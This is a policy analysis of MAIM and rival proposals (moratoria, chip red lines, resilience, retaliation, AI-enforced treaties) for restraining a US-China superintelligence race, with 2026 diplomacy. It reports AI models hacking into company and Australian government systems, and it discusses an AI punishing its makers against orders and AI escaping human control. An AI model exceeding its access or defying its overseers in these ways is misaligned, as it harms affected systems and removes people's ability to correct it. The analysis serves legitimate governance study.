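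If that is right, laboratories cannot make a race safe by doing more research before it starts. Somebody has to keep supervising and be free to slow down, and a state that fears falling behind will not feel free to slow down. Hendrycks said on Lawfare that competition largely determines what AI companies do, and that their extra safety research and blog posts "don't actually make much of a difference". He thought a difference would come from states deterring each other from building superintelligence, from secure chip supplies, and from keeping dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors. On this view, deterrence is a safety measure because it weakens the pressure that makes people neglect control.

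Mowshowitz thinks the paper's short section on losing control is excellent but doubts that the safeguards for a recursion would be enough. He argues that current methods for making AI follow instructions will not work on a superintelligence, and that good safeguards, if they existed, would be a reason to go ahead rather than to set up MAIM. That is true for a country confident of its lead, but its rival would still object, because excellent safeguards would make the leader's superintelligence a more dependable weapon.

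He also asks what a few months of sabotage would achieve. To approach the question, Delaney values a successful standoff by multiplying the chance of solving alignment with the extra time by the value of a future that the United States and China share. He values an American race by multiplying the chance of solving alignment without the extra time by the value of a future the United States dominates. He treats a nuclear war that grew out of sabotage as a separate outcome and leaves readers to value it themselves.

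Some invented numbers show how much depends on alignment. Suppose an American official values a future dominated by the United States at 100 and a shared future at 80, while a Chinese official values the same two futures at 10 and 80. Both value a future in which nobody solves alignment at 0, and both think there is a 50% chance that someone will solve it in a race.

| | American race | Standoff that does not help alignment | Standoff that raises the chance to 70% |
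|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the American official | 50 | 40 | 56 |
| Value to the Chinese official | 5 | 40 | 56 |

The Chinese official's fear of American dominance is enough to make him prefer the standoff in every case. The American official prefers it only if the extra time raises the chance of solving alignment above 62.5%. Even at 70%, a chance of about 11% that the standoff ends in a nuclear war, valued at 0, would cancel its advantage. A few months of delay would have to produce remarkable progress to raise the chance of solving alignment that far, so Mowshowitz's doubt is a serious problem for anyone trying to persuade the leading state.

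Delaney says that people can reasonably disagree about every quantity involved. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept even missile strikes and a risk of escalation to force one, while someone who fears nuclear winter more would want to avoid provoking a war. His formula is harder to apply if alignment is a wicked problem, because it may never be solved. Extra time would then help only if people used it to build institutions that could oversee AI indefinitely, and there would be no clear point at which it became safe to end a standoff.

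### Whether governments share the fear

Threats of sabotage depend on what governments fear. Hendrycks told Lawfare in March 2025 that he was not claiming China was already thinking in these terms. He expected more leaders to adopt the view Schmidt calls the San Francisco school, that AI could automate much of the economy within the decade.

China's officials had already written about losing control of AI before the paper appeared. According to a September 2024 AI safety framework prepared under the country's internet regulator, nobody could rule out a future AI that copied itself, sought power and competed with humans for control. An expanded version a year later added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario, as The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In a newspaper column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026),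 Catherine Thorbecke reports that Beijing's newest framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control.

The starkest warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") (青原, 2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated this passage on 27 November in an extract, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026).

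Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet, as jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence*. The post also cautions that the essay may express only the journal's view, that it does not call for slowing down, and that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely to mean a burst of intelligence.

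The essay also gives MAIM little support. Its author, Qing Yuan, concludes that no single country can manage these risks and recommends cooperation, starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. The essay attacks unnamed countries for export controls and for treating AI too much as a security matter. It also urges states to oppose anyone who puts their own security above others', and a Chinese diplomat could easily make the same complaint about American threats of sabotage.

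When Chinese officials write about American AI in particular, they express fear of what it could do to Chinese networks rather than fear of lost control. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. The official documents on lost control treat it as a risk of AI in general, including China's own, and do not single out American laboratories as likely to cause it. For MAIM to work as a defence against accidents, a government has to believe that its rival's project in particular is about to go wrong.

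American statements in the autumn of 2026 were mixed. Before meeting Xi at the White House on 24 September, Donald Trump said that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Two days later, Berkowitz reported that the two governments would meet by November for their new dialogue on superintelligence (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, according to jacquesthibs, Trump said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" and that superintelligence "may be too super".

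That last remark suggests some unease about the technology, which is much weaker than a belief that a Chinese laboratory might lose control of a recursion. The one specific commitment, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, was that humans should stay involved in military decisions. This addresses the erosion of human control over military command, a danger that Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose to address through deterrence. China's brief account of the meeting adds little detail.

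Chinese companies also talk openly about the activity that MAIM would forbid. According to jacquesthibs, the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies expect AI to match humans but not to far surpass them. A government that thought the same would have little reason to fear either a runaway superintelligence or an American one that ruled the world. Mowshowitz argues that a threat can deter only if everyone takes superintelligence seriously and knows that the others do. He considers a real threat that nobody believes a central way MAIM could fail.

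Judging by the published record, the Chinese state treats losing control of AI as a possibility worth planning for, and American leaders have begun to mention it. Neither has publicly linked that possibility to sabotage, though officials may fear more than they say.

Warnings about losing control of AI could still make it easier for a government to back down, even if they never led anyone to attack. Delaney suggests that a US government giving in to Chinese threats could say it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. That explanation works only if the public already finds those concerns believable.

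### The case for lost control as the driving reason

The best argument that the proposal rests mainly on fear of losing control comes from what Hendrycks wants deterrence to achieve. He told Lawfare that he now put the chance of a catastrophe, or of things going extremely badly for everyone, at roughly 50%, down from about 80% some years before. His first reason for feeling better was that "there's more of a strategy now", and he expected most of the reduction in risk to come from relations between the United States, China and Russia. Someone with these views would want a standoff mainly to stop states from racing past the point where anyone can keep control.

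This reading also explains why American authors would ask the United States to leave its own projects vulnerable. If superintelligence were sure to obey its makers, the country with the best chance of building it first would have an obvious reason to go ahead. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM would work, but they share the authors' worry about a catastrophe in which everyone loses. By November 2026 Hendrycks and Wang were warning publicly about uncontrolled AI, although statements made 20 months after the paper are only weak evidence of why they wrote it.

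Several parts of the paper don't fit well with the idea that it is driven mostly by fear of an accident. It tolerates the theft of model weights by a second government in a hurry, which someone with that fear would be unlikely to accept. Someone with that fear would also want inspectors to examine a project's safeguards, but the proposed inspections mostly check for forbidden activity. The paper also calls for putting more AI into armies and companies, which speeds up the first route to lost control that it describes.

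### The case for lost control as a supporting reason

The opposite reading is that the proposal rests mainly on fear of conquest, because MAIM is defined in terms of bids for dominance. Every government is familiar with that fear. It has led states to consider preventive attacks before, and it would motivate sabotage even if AI were perfectly obedient. Mowshowitz, who is convinced that superintelligence could destroy humanity, says that people who disagree should still expect the approach of superintelligence to threaten the power of everyone who is not building it. On this reading, the risk of losing control of AI makes the argument more complete by answering the objection that a state might fail to dominate its rivals. It also gives allies a reason to object, but it would rarely decide whether anyone attacked.

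Fear of a rival's dominance alone does not explain why the proposal draws its red line at full automation or insists that the final, joint project be slow. A state with only that fear would base its red line on the size of the rival's lead.

Fear of war can partly replace fear of uncontrolled AI as a reason for restraint. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should expect a race to build it to raise the risk of a great-power war. They list losing control and damage to liberal democracy as separate dangers. An American who took their argument seriously could support restraint without worrying about losing control of AI. But once the two powers had agreed on terms, fear of war would no longer be a reason for further caution, and it would not explain why they should accept only a tiny risk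 of losing control.

The evidence suggests that the proposal rests on both fears, in different ways. Fear of domination gives a rival most of its reason to threaten sabotage, while fear of losing control of AI gives the leading state its best reason to accept restraint and use the delay well. This arrangement is weakest when the race is close. In his reply to Wildeford and Delaney, Khoja wrote that states have less incentive to sabotage each other if they are confident that the gap between them will stay small. The danger of losing control depends on how capable the AI is and how well people supervise it, so a small gap does not reduce it. If the United States and China automated their AI research in the same month and trusted each other to keep pace, neither would have much reason to fear domination. Both could then let their AI systems recursively improve, and only a fear of accidents would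 give either government a reason to stop.

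## Other proposals for restraining a race to superintelligence

If the United States and China automated AI research at the same pace, MAIM might give neither a reason to stop. Other writers have proposed restraints that do not depend on one superpower fearing the other's lead. Some want to stop dangerous projects earlier, and others want countries to be able to survive them. Any such plan has to deal with both a careless leading state, which is likely to lose control of its AI, and a careful but ambitious one, which keeps control and uses the AI to dominate its rivals.

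### A moratorium backed by force

In *TIME* in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that countries first agree to a moratorium on frontier AI development, then back it with the threat of force. Members would be willing to bomb data centres even in countries that had not joined, as David Abecassis of MIRI recounts. Yudkowsky mainly fears AI that nobody can control, so it doesn't matter to him who owns the data centre. China might tolerate an American project only slightly ahead of its own under MAIM, whereas the moratorium would require both countries to stop their projects.

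The threat of an airstrike is most believable against smaller countries, which matter least. If the United States and China both signed, they could probably stop a smaller country by cutting off its chip supply, without an airstrike. If one of them refused, the members would have to attack a nuclear power over a rule it had never accepted, and they would risk the same retaliation as a saboteur under MAIM. The proposal therefore depends on persuading both superpowers to sign, which force can do little to achieve.

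### Red lines at chips and data centres

Abecassis considers fully automated research a dangerously late red line and would draw it earlier. States would threaten to act against the production of advanced chips, or against their concentration in data centres large enough for frontier AI. This threat would keep states from developing advanced AI at all, whereas MAIM lets them develop it up to a point.

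An early line is easier to monitor, because a chip factory or a giant data centre is hard to hide. It also gives a rival more time to investigate and negotiate before the danger is close, because a state that starts building a forbidden data centre still has years of work ahead. Abecassis accepts that an early line would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI.

A state gains little by crossing an earlier line, since one more chip factory does not bring dominance, so a modest penalty might be enough to deter it. But its rival also has less reason to carry out the threat, because one more factory does not put the rival in danger. A government that would hesitate to bomb a runaway research project would probably hesitate longer to bomb a factory under construction. A ban on making chips also does not affect the chips that companies already own.

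Abecassis suggests studying how to combine threats with inducements, such as credible promises to share the benefits of AI. China and the United States would probably both need some inducement to accept a deal, because he thinks neither is content with the current balance between them. China wants to match or overtake the United States in science and technology, and some Americans want to use AI to defend Western values against a rising China.

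### A halt compared with a sabotage regime

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways that governments might respond to advanced AI. In the first, countries build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use it to halt frontier development. In a US National Project, the American government races to control AI development worldwide. Under a light-touch approach, private companies carry on much as they do today. The fourth, "Threat of Sabotage", is close to MAIM. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of each:

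| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Lock-in means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. On these ratings, a sabotage regime is better than an American race on two of the four risks and no worse on the others. Compared with the light-touch approach, it lowers the risks of loss of control and misuse but raises the risk of war.

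Barnett and Scher work at MIRI, as Abecassis does, and they regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. Someone who thinks AI is easier to control would see less benefit in a halt and would mind the slower AI progress more. The low rating for the risk of war is doubtful, because it applies to a world in which the major powers have already agreed to halt. If those powers had to enforce the halt against a nuclear-armed holdout, they would be close to the situation that Barnett and Scher rate as high risk.

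Barnett and Scher worry that a sabotage regime stays stable only while states can see and damage each other's projects. States probably can as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. A halt has the same problem and might have to last much longer, since Barnett and Scher think safely resuming could take decades of research. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given model by two thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ after ten years, which a single H100 chip could perform in seven weeks. Progress would probably be slower during a halt, because researchers would have few chips for experiments. Even so, a halt that lasted decades would have to restrict algorithm research as well as data centres.

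Building the Off Switch would commit governments to less than the halt would, because they could help build it without promising to use it. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt that AI will escape control should want the switch, since the same monitoring would help against terrorism and sudden shifts in power. They also hope that a standoff based on sabotage could turn into such an agreement if states found credible ways to promise non-aggression or share the benefits of AI. A state that expected to win the race would still hesitate to help build a switch that could stop it from winning.

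### Resilience in place of threats

Mazarr, who helped write RAND's 2025 criticism of MAIM, thinks the proposal is designed for a sudden leap that is unlikely to happen. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Even a brilliant discovery takes years to exploit, because scientists must validate it and factories must make the product. If he is right, no single advance will let one country dominate the rest, and a preventive attack would gain the attacker little.

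The main danger he sees is a growing series of separate harms, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or an AI model doing damage that nobody intended. The 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests fit this expectation well.

His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists with biological weapons.
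- The United States improves its intelligence on foreign AI programmes and on early signs of accidents and misuse.
- It keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- It makes its AI industry and the rest of society harder to cripple.

Mazarr considers the last part the most important. It includes stronger cybersecurity, plans for working when important systems fail, and better methods for controlling AI. It also includes hiding, dispersing and defending AI facilities so that a first strike could not destroy them all. He wants an equivalent of the Cold War's secure nuclear forces.

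The plan depends heavily on progress being gradual. Mazarr accepts that a single, obvious threshold could change governments' calculations, and that they might act rashly if they merely believed one was near. The acceleration of AI research in 2026 makes his assumption less safe. Parts of the plan also conflict. If the United States hides and scatters its AI facilities, China will find it harder to check American promises, and if China does the same, American intelligence will have more trouble learning what it needs to know.

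Frelinger and Mueller also rely on resilience in their AGI Rideout strategy, which RAND published in April 2026, but they do not try to win, slow or otherwise manage the race. They think the main danger is an all-out race in which governments believe the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the United States would protect its AI industry from disruption and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Rivals would then have less to gain from aggression, and American leaders would keep more options open however AI developed.

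The United States could begin Rideout alone, without China's consent or trust, which is an important part of its appeal. Its weakness is that countermeasures have to keep up with the weapons, which Hendrycks and Khoja think will be impossible against superhuman engineers. Rideout includes no way to slow a state that has such engineers.

The earlier sabotage example, which uses invented numbers, shows how resilience could calm a rival. Sabotage is worthwhile only if its expected benefit is above 30. The table lists that benefit for two levels of danger.

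| Situation | 20% chance of lost control | 35% chance of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| No added resilience | 32 | 41 |
| The leader protects its data centres, so sabotage works 30% of the time instead of 40% | 24 | 31 |
| The threatened state improves its own defences, so being dominated costs it 50 instead of 100 | 24 | 35 |

At a 20% risk, either measure brings the benefit below 30 and removes the reason to attack. At 35%, neither is enough by itself, because protection against conquest does not reduce the damage from an escaped AI. At a 20% risk, the threatened state's own defences also cut its expected loss from the leader's project from 80 to 60, while the leader's bunkers leave that loss at 80 and make it harder to prevent.

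### Hardening and heavy retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy for winning the race, in which the United States hardens its AI projects, conceals their progress and commits in advance to massive retaliation for any sabotage. China would then not know where or when to strike, and would fear the retaliation.

This strategy is based on the view that the main danger is missing a chance of victory. Wildeford and Delaney point out that accepting MAIM would lock in the present balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. They call the strategy risky and do not recommend it, but they think it is not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks clear red lines and an agreed escalation ladder.

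Their own doubts about attribution apply to it as well, because the United States would have to know who had sabotaged a project before retaliating. A threat of massive retaliation over a spoiled training run is also hard to believe. Concealment could make deterrence harder still, because a rival that cannot see how far a project has progressed may assume the worst. If its leaders expect the project to end in their subjugation, the threat of retaliation may not deter them, because they have so much to lose by waiting.

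### Punishment by the superintelligence itself

These plans all rely on people for enforcement, but Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes leaving part of it to the AI. Governments and companies would publicly agree that anyone who breaks an AI treaty should lose more than they gained from doing so. A future superintelligence would probably learn of this agreement from its training data. If it shared ordinary human ideas of fairness, it could punish makers who had broken the treaty or refuse to reward them.

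Manheim starts from the danger that developers will keep racing well beyond what is prudent and that any treaty to stop them will tempt someone to cheat. His proposal relies on the AI rather than on inspectors or missiles, because developers who might hide a project from every foreign government would still have trouble hiding it from the AI they had built.

Manheim concedes that a superintelligence might not care about the agreement. He replies that building one would then be even more foolish, because its makers could not trust it. This is a good answer if the AI has its own goals, but much less convincing if it obeys the government that built it. Manheim thinks an obedient AI would also be untrustworthy and disastrous for its makers, though a government that wanted to dominate the world would probably consider obedience the best reason to trust it.

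The size of the punishment needed depends on how likely the AI is to be obedient. Leave aside the case where the AI escapes control altogether. Let a be the chance that it enforces the agreement, b the chance that it obeys its makers, G what they gain by cheating if it obeys, and F what they lose if it punishes them. Cheating does not pay if

a × F > b × G

If the gain is 10 and the makers think the AI is 70% likely to obey them, the punishment has to exceed about 23. If they are 95% sure, it has to exceed 190. Manheim is right that the punishment should be larger than the gain, but there may be no punishment large enough to deter a government that is good at making AI obedient.

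The proposal also conflicts with the ordinary aim of keeping AI under control, because developers cannot fully direct an AI that punishes them against their orders. Developers who worry about losing control would try to train this behaviour out of it, even if they had no plans to cheat. Manheim expects the agreement to shift incentives "at least marginally" but does not consider it sufficient for safety.

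### Careless leaders and ambitious ones

The plans differ most in what happens when the leading state is reckless.

| Plan | If the leader is careless | If the leader is careful but ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Works only if rivals act before the AI escapes | Works if rivals dare to carry out the threat |
| Moratorium, halt or early red lines | Work while dangerous projects need chips that others can find | Work on the same condition, but this leader has the most reason to refuse |
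| Resilience | Limits small accidents, but probably not an escaped superintelligence | Works if others have time to adapt |
| Hardening with retaliation | Protects the dangerous project | Helps the leader win |
| Punishment by the AI | Fails if the AI ignores the agreement | Fails if the AI obeys only its makers |

Unlike MAIM, a moratorium or an early red line stops both leaders' projects before anyone has to judge their safeguards. But a state confident in its own safety methods will see little reason to give up a lead because others are careless.

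Resilience is the more realistic protection against an ambitious leader in the AI race, provided the leader cannot quickly overcome nuclear weapons. Delaney, like Fearon, doubts that it could. He expects a transition lasting months or years to give China time to respond, although an unexpected breakthrough could catch China unprepared. These safeguards would not help against an escaped AI.

Some of these plans conflict. Bunkers and scattered data centres protect an AI industry from a first strike, but they would make it harder for other countries to verify a later halt. Protecting hospitals, power grids and water supplies reduces the harm from terrorists and small AI accidents without hiding anything an inspector would need to see.

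### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The talks between the United States and China in 2026 came closest to the reassurance Mazarr proposes, and they began with a danger both governments want to prevent. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful AI models away from non-state groups, and China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a dialogue between the governments, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). RAND's game-theory study offers some support for starting with a shared danger. Its basic model favours sabotage, but an extended version suggests that shared risks such as misuse and misalignment could make the two countries willing to cooperate on nonproliferation.

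The first session took place in September as part of trade consultations, China's commerce ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up the channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). That could matter as much as the AI channel, since a country that mistakes a stray AI agent for an attack may turn to its armed forces first.

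News of such an incident broke during the visit. Cory Alpert's Straits Times column *US v China* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers with no political decision behind it. China would have had more reason to suspect an attack than Australia, an American ally. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to get used to talking before they face a crisis.

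The talks cover AI in general, although the American name for them is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said that both countries had agreed to use the term, but *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, refers only to artificial intelligence. Bessent said in November that the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from AI risks and to prevent misunderstandings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. These aims do not require either country to limit what it builds.

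Bessent announced an understanding on human involvement in military decisions after the Shenzhen summit, but it is also limited. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how it would work. A state could keep the promise and still let AI design its own successors without supervision, because research is not a military operation.

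Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new limits among the strains on US-China relations. The limits restrict compute, as Abecassis recommends, but only for China. That may slow a careless Chinese project, but it also widens the American lead, which gives China more reason to fear an ambitious American project.
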